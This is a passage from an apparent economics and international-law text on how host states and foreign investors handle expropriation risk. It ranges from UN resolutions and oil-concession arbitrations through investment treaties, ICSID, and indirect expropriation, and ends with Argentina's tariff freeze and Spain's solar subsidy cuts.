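By the same arithmetic, investors are less safe when a ruler's position is insecure. Suppose a ruler values a dollar received next year at 0.9 of a dollar today, but has an even chance of losing power before then and cares only about money received while in office. The ruler's δ is then 0.45, below the 0.5 that an efficient investment needs without outside enforcement. This weakens the case for backloading in oil, because a promise of high taxes in year 12 is worth little to a president who expects to leave office in year four. A ruling family or a strong state oil company has more reason to wait.

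Lukyanov and Ly (2026), in *Taxing Capital to Protect It*, consider investors who do not know what kind of ruler they face. Some rulers always respect the tax law. Others respect it only as long as their reputation is worth more to them than the money they could grab. If the tax authority raises the tax on capital and lowers the tax on wages so that total revenue stays the same, less money is left for the second kind of ruler to grab. That ruler then becomes more likely to obey the law, as long as the wage tax was not already extremely high. Investment can rise despite the higher tax if the gain in safety is large enough. This only works if the ruler cannot also grab the ordinary tax revenue, which investors can't take for granted under a dictator.

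A company's threat to stay away forever is also hard to believe. After a seizure, both sides would gain from starting again, and a new minister may well invite the company back. Thomas and Worrall therefore examine a milder punishment, in which the company returns but the state gets the worst terms that still make sense for both sides. Agreements can survive this, but efficient investment requires a more patient state, with a δ of about 0.71 instead of 0.5. The state also gets a better deal. When both sides are extremely patient, it receives at least two-thirds of the surplus, whereas the company could keep nearly all of it under the threat of permanent departure.

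A state's patience does not protect the company if the state needs nothing more from it. In Thomas and Worrall's model, the company invests again every year and the state cannot run the business without it, but once a mine is finished, the company has already spent its 1,000. If the state can run the mine alone and earn 120 a year, it has no reason to settle for a tax of 80, and the longer it looks ahead, the more it gains by a seizure. If the company offered to match the 120, it would keep only 80 a year and lose 200 over the life of the mine. For the original promise to hold, the company would need to have something else the state wants, such as a second mine it has not yet built, or someone outside the agreement would have to penalize the state for the seizure.

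## From UN resolutions to investment treaties, 1959 to the 1990s

An outside tribunal can penalize a seizure only if the law requires the host state to compensate the investor and the investor has somewhere to bring a claim. Both conditions were in doubt in the 1950s. Western governments insisted on the Hull formula of prompt, adequate and effective compensation, while Latin American governments held to the Calvo doctrine of equal treatment for foreigners and nationals. Much of Asia and Africa had been under colonial rule when these positions developed, and the newly independent states took the argument to the UN General Assembly, where every country has one vote.

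### The contest at the United Nations

In 1952 Chile proposed that the right of peoples to self-determination should include "permanent sovereignty" over their natural wealth, according to the United Nations' official history, *Permanent Sovereignty over Natural Resources*. After ten years of drafting, the General Assembly adopted Resolution 1803 on 14 December 1962 by 87 votes to 2, with 12 abstentions. The United States voted in favour, France and South Africa voted against, and the Soviet bloc abstained.

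Under *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 1803 (XVII)* (1963), a state may nationalize property for reasons of public utility, security or national interest. It must pay the owner "appropriate compensation", in accordance with its own rules and with international law. The owner must try the host state's courts first, but the two sides may agree to arbitration. Private individuals, chosen by the two sides or a neutral official, then decide the dispute. The Assembly also declared that states must observe investment agreements in good faith.

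The word "appropriate" let both camps vote for the text. Yackee (2008), in *Pacta Sunt Servanda and State Promises to Foreign Investors*, notes that the United States took it to mean "adequate", and that Chile, which had drafted the wording, agreed. Nine years later Chile deducted so much for "excess profits" that it offered nothing for three of the copper mines it took.

Developing countries asked for much more after the oil price rise of 1973–74. On 1 May 1974 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a declaration on a New International Economic Order, a programme to change the rules of trade, aid and investment in favour of poorer countries. The declaration, *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 3201 (S-VI)* (1974), stated that these countries had 70 percent of the world's people and 30 percent of its income.

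In December 1974 the Assembly adopted *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 3281 (XXIX)*, the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States, which Mexico's president, Luis Echeverría, had proposed. Under Article 2, a state that nationalizes foreign property "should" pay appropriate compensation, taking into account its own laws and "all circumstances that the State considers pertinent". Its courts settle any dispute under its own law, unless all the states concerned freely agree otherwise. The Charter omitted the earlier reference to international law, which brought it close to the Calvo doctrine.

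Fourteen mostly Western countries had tried to amend the draft Charter in committee, but the majority defeated every amendment put to a vote. The committee's record, *1648th meeting* (1974), shows 104 votes for the clause on compensation, 16 against and 6 abstentions. The whole Charter passed the UN General Assembly by 120 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions. In committee, the six opponents had been the United States, Britain, West Germany, Belgium, Denmark and Luxembourg, while France, Japan and Canada were among those abstaining. The Charter therefore lacked the support of the countries that most large investors came from.

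Some of the Charter's supporters also had doubts. In the Assembly's *2315th Plenary Meeting* (1974), Sweden's delegate argued that an international court should settle a dispute if the local courts left the investor's home state dissatisfied. Fiji's delegate wanted the clause to mention international law and warned against removing one injustice while making another possible. China's delegate supported the Charter but said it would still be "only a text on paper". Such General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, so their legal effect depended largely on how arbitrators treated them.

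### Can a state bind itself not to nationalize?

Lawyers already disagreed about the legal consequences when a state took a concession it had promised not to take. Baldus (1964), in *State Competence to Terminate Concession Agreements with Aliens*, describes a traditional view in which a concession is property like any other, so a state may take it if it pays compensation. Many Western lawyers held the newer view that the promise removes the state's right to take the concession. On that view, a tribunal should order the state to perform the contract, or to pay the company's lost profits if performance is no longer possible.

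The newer view rested partly on the old maxim *pacta sunt servanda* (agreements must be kept) and partly on the fear that companies would stop investing if states could cancel at will. Baldus thought the question unsettled and sided with the host states. Foreign companies could become a source of political power over a new country, and a Burmese delegate had reminded the UN that the British East India Company had first colonized Burma.

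The difference matters for the obsolescing bargain. If the promise only obliges the state to pay damages, a government can always seize the mine and pay, so the company's protection is worth as much as the damages it can collect. If the promise removes the right to seize, the company can ask for the mine back.

Arbitrators had favoured the companies before the wave of nationalizations. In 1958 a tribunal upheld Aramco's exclusive right to transport its Saudi oil after Saudi Arabia had promised priority to the shipowner Aristotle Onassis. The arbitrators wrote that a sovereign state can bind itself irrevocably through a concession. In 1963 an arbitrator awarded Sapphire, a small Canadian company, about $2.6 million against Iran's state oil company. Sapphire had spent only about $600,000, but the award also covered part of the profit it might have made. Saudi Arabia responded to such rulings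 in 1963 by forbidding its government bodies to sign arbitration agreements with foreign investors.

The stabilization clauses got their hardest test in Libya, where BP, Texaco and its partner, and the Libyan American Oil Company (LIAMCO) held nearly identical concessions. Libya refused to take part in any of the three arbitrations, so the president of the International Court of Justice appointed a single arbitrator for each, as the contracts allowed.

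In BP's case, the Swedish judge Gunnar Lagergren found in a single paragraph that Libya had committed a "fundamental breach" of the concession. He also held that the seizure violated international law because Libya had acted in political retaliation. But he would not order Libya to return the oilfield, which left BP with a claim for damages. Before he set the amount, BP settled for an immediate payment of about £17.4 million.

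René-Jean Dupuy, a French law professor, went furthest in holding a state to its contract in the Texaco case, often called TOPCO. He accepted that every state has the right to nationalize, but reasoned that a state uses its sovereignty when it signs a contract and cannot later cite that sovereignty to escape it. The abridged award, *Texaco Overseas Petroleum Company v. The Government of the Libyan Arab Republic* (1977), quotes the stabilization clause, under which Libya could not change the companies' contractual rights without their consent. Dupuy thought the clause was compatible with permanent sovereignty because it covered only certain companies for a limited time, and Libya remained free to legislate for everyone else.

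Dupuy also decided that the 1974 Charter had not changed the law, because the industrial countries had rejected its rule on compensation, whereas Resolution 1803 had support from both rich and poor countries. He ordered Libya to perform its contracts, according to the summary in *Texaco Overseas Petroleum Company v. Government of the Libyan Arab Republic* (1977), from the arbitration council ICCA. Libya never performed them, but within months it settled by promising the companies $152 million worth of crude oil.

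Sobhi Mahmassani, a Lebanese jurist, read almost the same contract differently in LIAMCO's case. He held that a state may end a concession early for a public purpose and without discrimination, but that its sovereignty does not excuse it from paying compensation. He thought the compensation should be "equitable" because countries disagreed about lost profits. He awarded lost profits for one of LIAMCO's concession areas, where they were reasonably certain, but not for another. In total, he awarded LIAMCO about $80 million.

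Kuwait's dispute with Aminoil, an American company, concerned a 60-year concession granted in 1948. Article 17 barred the ruler from annulling it by legislation or "any other act whatever". But the two sides had rewritten the terms in 1961 and again in the 1970s, each time in Kuwait's favour. The award, *Kuwait v. The American Independent Oil Company (AMINOIL)* (1982), describes their last negotiations. As oil prices quadrupled, Aminoil's annual profit rose from about $4 million in 1973 to about $41 million in 1976, even after Kuwait had raised its share. In 1977 the company asked to keep $18 to $20 million a year, and Kuwait would allow no more than $7.5 million. Kuwait ended the concession that September.

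The tribunal found that Article 17 did not prevent the nationalization. It accepted that a state can promise not to nationalize, but held that such a serious promise had to be explicit and should cover only a fairly short period. General wording in a 60-year contract was not enough. The nature of the concession had also changed as Aminoil gave way to Kuwait's demands. One of the three arbitrators, Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, thought the clause did make the seizure unlawful. But all three rejected Kuwait's argument that permanent sovereignty made such guarantees void. They valued Kuwait's net debt at $83 million in 1977, and allowances for interest and inflation raised this to about $179 million by 1982.

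| Award | Did the promise rule out nationalization? | Remedy ordered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP v. Libya, 1973 | not decided on the clause; Libya broke the contract and international law | damages | settlement with a £17.4 million payment |
| TOPCO v. Libya, 1977 | yes, for a limited period | performance of the contracts | settlement for $152 million in oil |
| LIAMCO v. Libya, 1977 | no, but the state had to pay | damages | award of about $80 million |
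| Aminoil v. Kuwait, 1982 | no, because the clause was too general | compensation | award of about $179 million |

The arbitrators never agreed on whether a state can give up the right to nationalize, but none of the four companies recovered its oilfields. A stabilization clause could make a seizure more expensive for the host state. In a 1979 case between the Italian company AGIP and the Congo, for example, the tribunal relied on the clause to award full compensation, including lost profits. Compensation is second best for a company that wants to keep its mine, but it may deter a government that expects to have to pay it.

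### The first treaties and the ICSID Convention

Aminoil and the others could sue because their contracts contained arbitration clauses. A company that had simply bought land or built a factory usually had no such contract and still needed its home state to take up the claim. Investment treaties, in which states promise to protect each other's investors, eventually let these companies bring claims themselves.

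West Germany and Pakistan signed the first modern bilateral investment treaty in November 1959. Each country promised not to expropriate the other's investors without compensation and to let them transfer their profits home. But only the two governments could bring a dispute under the treaty, so a German company in Pakistan still depended on the West German government to pursue its claim.

A World Bank convention of 1965, which took effect the next year, created the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), where an investor can bring a claim directly against a host state. Latin American governments had voted together against the plan at the Bank's 1964 meeting in Tokyo because it took disputes away from local courts. In return, the convention offered them limits on intervention by investors' home states, since it was meant to replace gunboat diplomacy as well as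 local courts. A home state may not use diplomatic protection while ICSID arbitration is under way, and may step in again only if the host state ignores the award.

A state that joins ICSID must still consent in writing before it can be party to a case. Once both sides have consented, neither can withdraw its consent alone. At first, states usually gave this consent in a contract with one company. Some later gave it in their investment laws, and from the late 1960s a few treaties contained it too.

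A host state's consent in a treaty is a standing offer to arbitrate with any investor from the other country, including companies it has never dealt with. An investor accepts the offer by filing a claim. A tribunal first decided a case on this basis in 1990, when it awarded $460,000 to a Hong Kong company that had lost its shrimp farm during a military operation in Sri Lanka. The tribunal found insufficient proof that government forces had destroyed the farm, but held that the state had failed to protect it. Sri Lanka had consented to arbitration in a treaty with Britain, not in a contract with the company.

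A new government cannot easily take back this kind of offer. Many treaties run for ten years or more before either side can leave, and existing investments then usually keep their protection for another ten to twenty. A minister who does not feel bound by a predecessor's promise would therefore have to wait for most of the life of a mine before the protection ended.

Most treaties contain a similar set of promises. The host state must:

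- pay compensation if it expropriates, whether directly or indirectly
- treat investors fairly and equitably, a standard that most treaties leave undefined
- treat them at least as well as its own investors and those of any third country
- allow them to transfer money abroad

Many treaties also have an umbrella clause, in which the state promises to honour its other commitments to investors. Under such a clause, breaching an ordinary contract can also breach the treaty, though tribunals have disagreed about how broadly the clause applies. It is harder to say how much a government can change its taxes or regulations before it owes compensation, which depends largely on the law of indirect expropriation.

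### What the state has to pay

Each side usually appoints one arbitrator, and a third presides. If they find that the state has expropriated an investment, most treaties require the state to pay its fair market value just before the seizure, or before news of the seizure lowered the price. A mine or an oil concession seldom has a market price, so tribunals estimate what a buyer would have paid. For a business with a record of profits, they often add up the income the owner could have expected, discounting later years because money that comes later is worth less and may not come at all.

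Suppose the host state seizes the mine after five years. The company spent 1,000 on the mine and has written off half, so the book value is 500. The company expected to keep 120 a year for another five years, or 320 a year if the ore price had just doubled and the tax was fixed.

| Method | Compensation at the old ore price | Compensation after the price doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Book value | 500 | 500 |
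| Future income, discounted at 5 percent a year | 520 | 1,385 |
| Future income, discounted at 10 percent | 455 | 1,213 |
| Future income, discounted at 15 percent | 402 | 1,073 |

At the old price, the methods give similar results. During a boom, when governments are most likely to seize property, market value costs the state more than twice as much as book value. This helps explain why Chile insisted on book value and why investors wanted treaties to rule it out. Market value also depends on the discount rate, and experts for the two sides can defend very different rates. Where a project has no record of profits, a tribunal may award the investor the amount spent, as one did in 1990 for a Syrian investor's unfinished hotel in Ghana.

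Full compensation deters a state that would run the mine badly more than one that can leave the company in place and tax it more heavily. If the state raises its tax to the limit as soon as the mine opens, it takes 1,900 instead of 800, so it gains 1,100 and the company loses 1,100. If a tribunal awards the whole loss, the state only has to give back the extra 1,100, and with a one in five chance of never paying, it still comes out 220 ahead on average. If the state instead seizes the mine and can earn only 1,200 from it, it gains 400 compared with the agreed tax, while the company loses the 1,200 it would have kept. The state then loses money by seizing the mine unless it expects to pay less than a third of the award.

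### Annulment, enforcement and immunity

Neither the state nor the investor can appeal an ICSID award. Either can ask a new committee of three to annul it, but only if the tribunal was improperly formed, clearly exceeded its powers, had a corrupt member, seriously departed from a basic rule of procedure or failed to give reasons. A mistake about the law is not enough. The committee cannot substitute its own decision, so after an annulment the investor may bring the case again before a new tribunal. In the mid-1980s one committee annulled an award that had rejected a company's claims against Cameroon, and another annulled an award against Indonesia. Lawyers worried that annulment was becoming a form of appeal.

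If the host state does not pay, the investor can take the award to the courts of any other ICSID member, which must enforce the sum as if it were a final judgment of their own, without reviewing the case. This duty covers only money. An order like Dupuy's, that a state restore a concession, is binding on the state, but foreign courts do not have to enforce it. In practice, then, the convention favored the traditional position in the dispute Baldus described, that a state may take property if it pays.

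For awards made outside ICSID, investors rely on the New York Convention of 1958, which gives national courts a few more reasons to refuse enforcement, such as a conflict with their own public policy. Yackee thinks this convention largely solved the problem of enforcement. That seems right for getting a court to recognize the debt, but the investor must then find assets to seize.

Foreign courts generally protect a state's property, and the ICSID Convention leaves this immunity intact. In the United States and Britain, laws passed in the 1970s let creditors seize property that a state uses for commerce, such as a cargo it is selling. They still protect embassies, warships and, in most cases, the reserves of a central bank. A state oil company may own tankers and bank accounts abroad, but it is usually a separate legal person that does not owe the state's debts. For example, after a timber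 company won an ICSID award against Liberia, American courts in 1986 and 1987 recognized the debt but refused to let the company seize the bank accounts of Liberia's embassy or the fees that foreign shipowners paid to its ship registry. The fees were protected because they were tax revenue.

Governments have reason to keep these rules because every state that hosts foreign property also has embassies and reserves abroad. Under the rules, an investor's award is most useful against a state that trades a great deal or needs foreign loans, and such a state already had reasons to keep its promise.

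Political risk insurance lets investors avoid the wait. The investor pays a premium, and if the host state expropriates the investment or blocks the transfer of money, the insurer compensates the investor and takes over the claim. The insurer is often a government agency, as it was for Kennecott in Chile. In 1988 the World Bank Group added its own insurer, the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency. A host state that seizes an insured mine then owes money to a foreign government or to a body linked to its main lender, either of which is harder to ignore than a private company.

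### Why states signed

Many of the governments that voted for the Charter in 1974 later signed treaties that contradicted it. The number of investment treaties grew from fewer than 400 at the end of the 1980s to more than 1,800 by the end of 1999.

One explanation for the treaties is that governments wanted to bind themselves. By the 1990s many had stopped believing that foreign investment kept their countries dependent, and they were selling state companies and looking for capital. As in Eaton and Gersovitz's model, a government that intends to keep its promises can gain from a penalty for breaking them.

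The legal scholar Andrew Guzman argued in *Why LDCs Sign Treaties That Hurt Them* (1998) that competition pushed developing countries into treaties that left them worse off as a group. Weak protection for investors had worked like a cartel, since it let all host states demand better terms after a company had invested. But each state could draw investment away from the others by offering a firm guarantee.

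The mine example shows how this could happen. Suppose two host states have identical deposits, and one company will build a single mine and pay the agreed tax of 80 a year. Without a treaty, there is a 15 percent chance that the state later takes the full 1,900, so the state's expected income is 965, and the company still expects a profit of 35. A treaty removes the risk, which lowers the state's expected income to 800 and raises the company's profit to 200. If both states offer the same terms, each has an even chance of getting the mine.

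| | The other state has no treaty | The other state has a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Average income without a treaty | 483 | 0 |
| Average income with a treaty | 800 | 400 |

Each state does better by signing, whatever the other does, but when both sign, each gets 400 instead of 483. They lose out only if the company would have invested without a treaty. If the risk were 25 percent, the company would build in neither state at that tax without a treaty, and both would gain from signing. Ryan Bubb and Susan Rose-Ackerman have shown with a formal model that host states can be better off as a group with treaties. Whether Guzman's title is right therefore depends on how much investment the treaties brought in.

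*Competing for Capital* (2006), which Guzman wrote with Zachary Elkins and Beth Simmons, tests the role of competition in treaty signing from 1960 to 2000. They found that a country was more likely to sign after its competitors for investment had signed. This fits Guzman's theory, but countries that compete for the same factories may also have followed the same fashion or advice.

Yackee disputes Guzman's starting claim that the Charter left host states unable to bind themselves. Arbitrators went on enforcing contracts through the 1970s, so a state could reassure a particular oil company by signing a contract with an arbitration clause, without a treaty that opened it to claims from every investor in another country. The oil awards support this for companies large enough to negotiate such a contract. They are weaker evidence that a contract was sufficient protection, since a company that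 won an award did not necessarily collect the money, and small investors seldom had a contract with the state.

Both theories assume that governments knew what they were signing. Lauge Poulsen, a political scientist who interviewed officials for *Bounded Rationality and Economic Diplomacy* (2015), found that many did not. They often saw the treaties as gestures of goodwill to sign during state visits, and expected them to bring investment with almost no drawbacks. Pakistan had signed the first investment treaty in 1959, but when a Swiss company filed a claim against the country in 2001, officials could find no record of how Pakistan had negotiated the treaty the company relied on.

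There was some excuse for this, because investors brought only 21 cases to ICSID in its first twenty years, mostly under contracts rather than treaties. An official in 1990 had little reason to think a treaty dangerous. From 1987 to July 2008, investors brought 248 cases. Poulsen and Emma Aisbett found that governments tended to become more cautious about signing treaties only after investors had brought a claim against their own country, and paid much less attention to claims against others. Many host states therefore discovered how firmly they had bound themselves only when the first claim against them arrived. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that governments had carefully decided to accept the risk of being sued in return for investment.

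## Creeping and indirect expropriation

In many of the claims that surprised host states, the investors still owned their businesses but complained about a refused permit, a new tax or a frozen price. According to *"Indirect Expropriation" and the "Right to Regulate" in International Investment Law* (Yannaca-Small, 2004), a survey for the OECD, such disputes had replaced the nationalization disputes of the 1970s and 1980s. The newer disputes are harder to judge because ordinary government action also costs investors money.

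### How a state takes value and leaves the title

The simplest method is a tax. *Covert Confiscation* (Esberg and Perlman 2021) describes how Jamaica raised its levies on foreign-owned bauxite mines by 470 percent in 1974. The government had promised one of the companies, Revere Copper, that taxes would stay as agreed for 25 years. Revere closed its operation and claimed on its political risk insurance. The insurer, a US government agency, objected that Revere still had all its property, but the arbitrators found that breaking the promise had much the same effect on the company's control as taking the property.

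When costs are rising, a price freeze works like a tax that goes to customers instead of the treasury. If the state refuses a permit, the owner can be left with a finished plant that it is not allowed to open. The state can also make the owner sell shares to local partners at a low price, or let officials harass the company with inspections and arrests. Twenty-five policemen took over the offices of an American telephone operator in Côte d'Ivoire in 2003. The government deplored the incident and said it had never expropriated a foreign company.

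Currency controls are less visible than outright seizure. In January 2013 Argentina's official exchange rate was 4.95 pesos to the dollar, while the black market paid about 7.4. A company that brought in dollars and had to exchange them at the official rate lost about a third of their value, and then had trouble taking its profits out of the country. Graham, Johnston and Kingsley (2015), in *Even Constrained Governments Steal*, estimate that the state collected about $225 million a day in this way. At that pace, the total would match their $10.5 billion valuation of the state's 2012 seizure of the oil company YPF in about 47 days. The daily figure probably overstates the state's gain, because part of the money went to importers who could buy dollars at the official rate.

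### Why a government may prefer it

Indirect expropriation keeps a company's foreign engineers at work, so a state can gain more by raising taxes than by seizing the business. It is also easier to deny, especially if the company has signed a new contract under pressure. In 2012, Kyrgyzstan's parliament blocked the nationalization of a Canadian-owned gold mine but allowed a commission to work on a revised contract that favoured the state.

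An investor told Graham and his co-authors that expropriation is an event people can measure, whereas a currency restriction "happens in banks, under the table on dark Saturday nights". In their model, the expected political penalty for breaking a promise is the chance that someone holds the government to account, multiplied by the size of the penalty. Suppose a seizure would bring a government 100 with an expected penalty of 60, while currency controls would bring it 40 with an expected penalty of 10. Its net gain is 40 from the seizure and 30 from the controls, so it chooses the seizure. If a stronger parliament raises both expected penalties by half, the net gain falls to 10 for the seizure and 25 for the controls, so the government switches to currency controls.

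Graham and colleagues tested this with ratings from Credendo, a large political risk insurer, for up to 139 developing countries. They compared each country with itself over time. When checks on the government rose by one standard deviation, the rated risk of expropriation fell by 0.6 standard deviations, while the rated risk of currency restrictions hardly changed. But the ratings are forecasts, and Credendo may have assumed that parliaments prevent seizures.

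Esberg and Perlman studied actual takings, combining the counts by Kobrin and Minor with later data for a total of 628 acts in 89 developing countries between 1960 and 2006. They call a taking overt if the state does it openly by law or decree. Covert takings include forced sales, forced contract changes, and seizures outside the law that the government carries out or tolerates. About 54.5 percent of the acts were overt and 45.5 percent covert.

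Among governments that took something, those with stronger legislatures were more likely to use covert methods. Moving from a fairly weak legislature to a fairly strong one reduced the likelihood that a taking was overt by about 24 percent. When Esberg and Perlman also included years in which governments took nothing, stronger legislatures were associated with fewer overt takings but had no clear association with covert ones. Esberg and Perlman (2023) reached the same conclusion with data up to 2014.

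The count probably misses many quiet takings, since it relies heavily on press and government reports. The covert group also includes conspicuous acts such as the police raid in Côte d'Ivoire. The count excludes regulation that costs a company money without transferring its property, so it omits many of the measures that investors now challenge.

Rulers who face no real parliament may also want to look lawful. The American Economic Association's *The economics of autocratic legalism* (2023) describes work by Dan Cao and Roger Lagunoff, who suggest that this motive helps explain how property has changed hands in Russia and China.

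### When does a measure become a taking?

Most older treaties forbid measures equivalent to expropriation unless the state pays compensation, but do not explain how to recognize such measures. Arbitrators have worked this out case by case, and because earlier awards do not bind them, they have developed several tests.

**Loss of control.** Starrett, an American builder, agreed in 1974 to build apartments outside Tehran. Buyers paid about $88.5 million in advance for the first 1,600 apartments, which by Starrett's account were three-quarters finished in September 1978, as the Iranian revolution grew. In January 1980 the housing ministry appointed a temporary manager. Starrett claimed $112.7 million before a tribunal that Iran and the United States set up in 1981 to settle claims arising from the revolution.

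In *Starrett Housing Corp. v. Iran* (1983), Iran told the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal that it had never nationalized Starrett's project, which faced a loss of about $50 million, and that it had asked the American managers to come back. The arbitrators decided that an owner who cannot freely choose managers and contractors has lost the use of the property. They dated the taking to the end of January 1980, and refused to date it earlier because investors have to bear the risk of strikes, disturbances and even revolutions.

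The final award followed in 1987. Ameli (1987), the arbitrator Iran had appointed, objected that the proper deductions would have wiped out the value of Starrett's business. The largest part of the award was $33.5 million for loans that Starrett said it had made to the project.

An investor who loses a lot of money but keeps control of the business may not have a claim for expropriation. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal rejected a shipping company's claim over a bank account because the money was still available in Iranian rials, which suggests that currency controls are hard to challenge as expropriation. In a later case, Mexico effectively stopped an American trader from exporting cigarettes, but he lost his expropriation claim because he still controlled his company.

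**Expropriation judged by effect alone.** In 1993 the American company Metalclad bought a Mexican firm that held federal permits for a hazardous-waste landfill in Guadalcázar. The town stopped construction in October 1994 because Metalclad had no municipal permit. Metalclad applied for one, which it said federal officials had advised, and kept building. The town refused the permit thirteen months later, when the landfill was almost finished. In 1997 the state governor put the site inside a nature reserve for cacti.

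In *Metalclad Corporation v. The United Mexican States* (2000), an ICSID tribunal defined expropriation to include any interference that deprives the owner of the use or expected benefit of property "in whole or in significant part", even if the state gains nothing. It held that the governor's decree creating an ecological reserve on the landfill site would alone have amounted to expropriation, whatever his motive. Metalclad sought about $90 million for lost profits. Because the landfill had never operated, the tribunal awarded $16.7 million, based on what the company had spent.

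The tribunal's main reasoning relied on the federal assurances and the town's lack of authority as well as on effect. But in 2001 a Canadian court, which could review the award because the arbitration was legally seated in Vancouver, rejected most of that reasoning, though it upheld the finding on the reserve. Taken literally, the effect test would require a state to compensate the owner whenever it closed a dangerous factory.

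**Proportionality.** The Spanish company Tecmed bought a landfill near the Mexican city of Hermosillo in 1996. Two years later, after local protests, the federal environmental agency refused to renew its permit. In 2003 a tribunal considered whether the company's loss was in reasonable proportion to the public aim, a test it took from the European Court of Human Rights. It found an expropriation because Tecmed's breaches of its permit were minor, the agency had not shown a serious danger, and the company had agreed to move the landfill. The tribunal awarded about $5.5 million of the $52 million claimed, plus compound interest, according to the extracts on Trans-Lex. This test takes account of the state's reasons, but three arbitrators decide how much weight to give a town's fears.

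Under the police powers doctrine, good-faith regulation is not a taking, even if it is costly. California banned the petrol additive MTBE because it was leaking into groundwater. Methanex, a Canadian company that made an ingredient of MTBE, claimed about $970 million from the United States. In 2005 the tribunal dismissed the claim and ordered Methanex to pay about $4 million in costs. It held that a non-discriminatory rule for a public purpose, adopted with due process, is not expropriation unless the government had specifically promised the investor not to regulate. A mining company with a stabilization clause could rely on that exception.

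Uruguay required health warnings to cover 80 percent of cigarette packets and allowed only one version of each brand. Philip Morris withdrew seven of its 13 products there and claimed about $22 million. In 2016 a tribunal rejected the claim because Uruguay had acted in good faith to protect health. It also noted that the company's business in Uruguay was still valuable, so Philip Morris would probably have lost under the effect test as well.

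The choice of arbitrators can matter as much as the legal test. In September 2001 two tribunals ruled ten days apart on the same dispute over a Czech television station. Ronald Lauder, the American investor behind the station, had sued in his own name under one treaty, and CME, a Dutch company he controlled, had sued under another. Lauder's tribunal found no expropriation, but CME's found that the Czech media council had left a company "with assets, but without business", and the Czech Republic later had to pay about $270 million plus interest.

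### Narrower definitions and "fair and equitable treatment"

After the first claims under NAFTA, the North American trade agreement behind the Metalclad case, the United States and Canada began to fear such claims against themselves. Their 2004 model treaties require arbitrators to consider the economic impact of a measure, the investor's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. Under both models, non-discriminatory rules to protect public welfare, such as health or the environment, are not indirect expropriation except in rare circumstances. The EU's 2016 agreement with Canada has a similar rule, with an exception for "manifestly excessive" measures. Some of Brazil's recent treaties leave out indirect expropriation, but many older treaties with the short definition are still in force.

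Most treaties also promise investors fair and equitable treatment, and investors have increasingly relied on this promise. Metalclad won on this ground as well as on expropriation. Tribunals often ask whether the state upset expectations it had created. An investor making this claim does not have to show a near-total loss.

The mine shows why this matters. The state promised a tax of 80 a year, which left the company 120.

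| Tax per year | Company's yearly income | Taken beyond the promise over ten years | Claim of expropriation | Possible compensation for unfair treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 90 | 300 | probably fails | 300 |
| 150 | 50 | 700 | probably fails | 700 |
| 185 | 15 | 1,050 | may succeed | 1,050 |

If the company could sue only for expropriation, the state could take slightly less than would count as expropriation and pay no compensation. The company can recover these smaller losses through a claim of unfair treatment if the tribunal treats the state's promise about the tax as binding. But many treaties exempt most taxes from the fair treatment standard, so the outcome can depend on whether the state takes the money through a tax or in some other way.

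The standard of fair and equitable treatment is also vague. The Tecmed tribunal expected a state to act consistently and with complete transparency, which few governments do even towards their own citizens. In 2001 the three NAFTA governments declared that NAFTA's clause on fair and equitable treatment required no more than the minimum standard of customary international law. The EU's agreement with Canada lists what counts as a breach, such as denial of justice and manifest arbitrariness.

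### Argentina's frozen tariffs

In the early 1990s Argentina sold its utilities, many of them to foreign investors. The law then fixed the peso at one dollar. To attract buyers, the government let gas companies calculate their tariffs in dollars and raise them every six months in line with American prices. This protected investors against inflation and devaluation. But the pipelines, like the Asian power stations that worried Vernon, could not be moved and mostly served local voters.

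Argentina suspended the inflation adjustments in 2000, when its own prices were falling. Late in 2001 the economy collapsed. The government restricted bank withdrawals, the president resigned after deadly riots, and the country defaulted on its debt. In January 2002 a new law ended the link to the dollar, converted tariffs to pesos at one peso to the dollar, and froze them. By the middle of the year a dollar cost about 3.5 pesos. A gas bill of $10 had become 10 pesos, worth less than $3, while many of the companies' debts were still in dollars. Under the original promise the customer would have owed 35 pesos, at a time when more than half the population was poor.

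CMS, an American company that owned almost 30 percent of a gas pipeline business, won $133.2 million from Argentina in 2005. The tribunal found no expropriation, because the investors still owned and ran the business, but held that Argentina had treated CMS unfairly. It rejected Argentina's defence that the crisis had left it no choice. A year later, in a claim by LG&E, another American company, a different tribunal accepted that defence for the period from December 2001 to April 2003. It later awarded LG&E $57.4 million for losses outside that period. Both tribunals applied the same treaty to the same law, and Francisco Rezek sat on both as an arbitrator.

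The LG&E tribunal made the more useful distinction. Almost any government would have stopped gas bills from more than tripling within months. But the promise of dollar tariffs was meant to protect investors from devaluation, so the devaluation alone could not permanently release Argentina from it. The freeze began as a response to a crisis but turned into a hold-up. From 2003 to 2007 the economy grew by 8 to 9 percent a year, yet most household tariffs stayed frozen, and Congress kept extending the emergency law until 2017. The government also pressed companies to drop their arbitration claims before it would agree to new tariffs.

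This hurt Argentina in other ways too. Cheap gas encouraged people to use more of it and gave producers little reason to look for more. In 2004 Argentina began to cut its gas exports to Chile, and it later became a net importer of gas.

### Spain's solar cuts

In 2007 Spain guaranteed solar plants a fixed price for their electricity for 25 years. For many plants, this was roughly ten times the market price. The government said that later revisions would not affect plants already in operation. It had planned for about 400 megawatts, but investors had built more than 3,000 by the end of 2008.

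Spain's electricity bills did not cover the cost of the system, and the accumulated debt passed €25 billion. In 2010 Spain limited the hours for which existing solar plants could receive the guaranteed price. In 2013 it replaced that price with a "reasonable return" of about 7.4 percent a year before tax over a plant's whole life, and it counted what the plant had already earned toward that return. For example, a plant with a 30-year life might have cost 100 and made a profit of 10 a year in its first five years. Ignoring interest, it could then earn only about 6.9 a year for the remaining 25. When Chile deducted "excess profits", it had also judged past earnings by a limit it chose afterwards.

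Spain's actions can be seen as opportunistic because nearly all the cost of a solar plant comes at the start, so its owner will keep it running at almost any price. Spain had also stopped supporting new plants in 2012, so it had less need of investors' trust. Spanish governments had caused part of the debt themselves by holding household electricity prices below cost since about 2000, before the solar boom.

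In Spain's defense, the country was in a deep recession, with unemployment at about 26 percent in 2013, and a steep fall in the price of solar panels had made the original terms look extravagant. The same cuts applied to Spanish and foreign investors. Tens of thousands of Spanish households had put savings into solar plants, and unlike the foreign investors, they could not go to arbitration.

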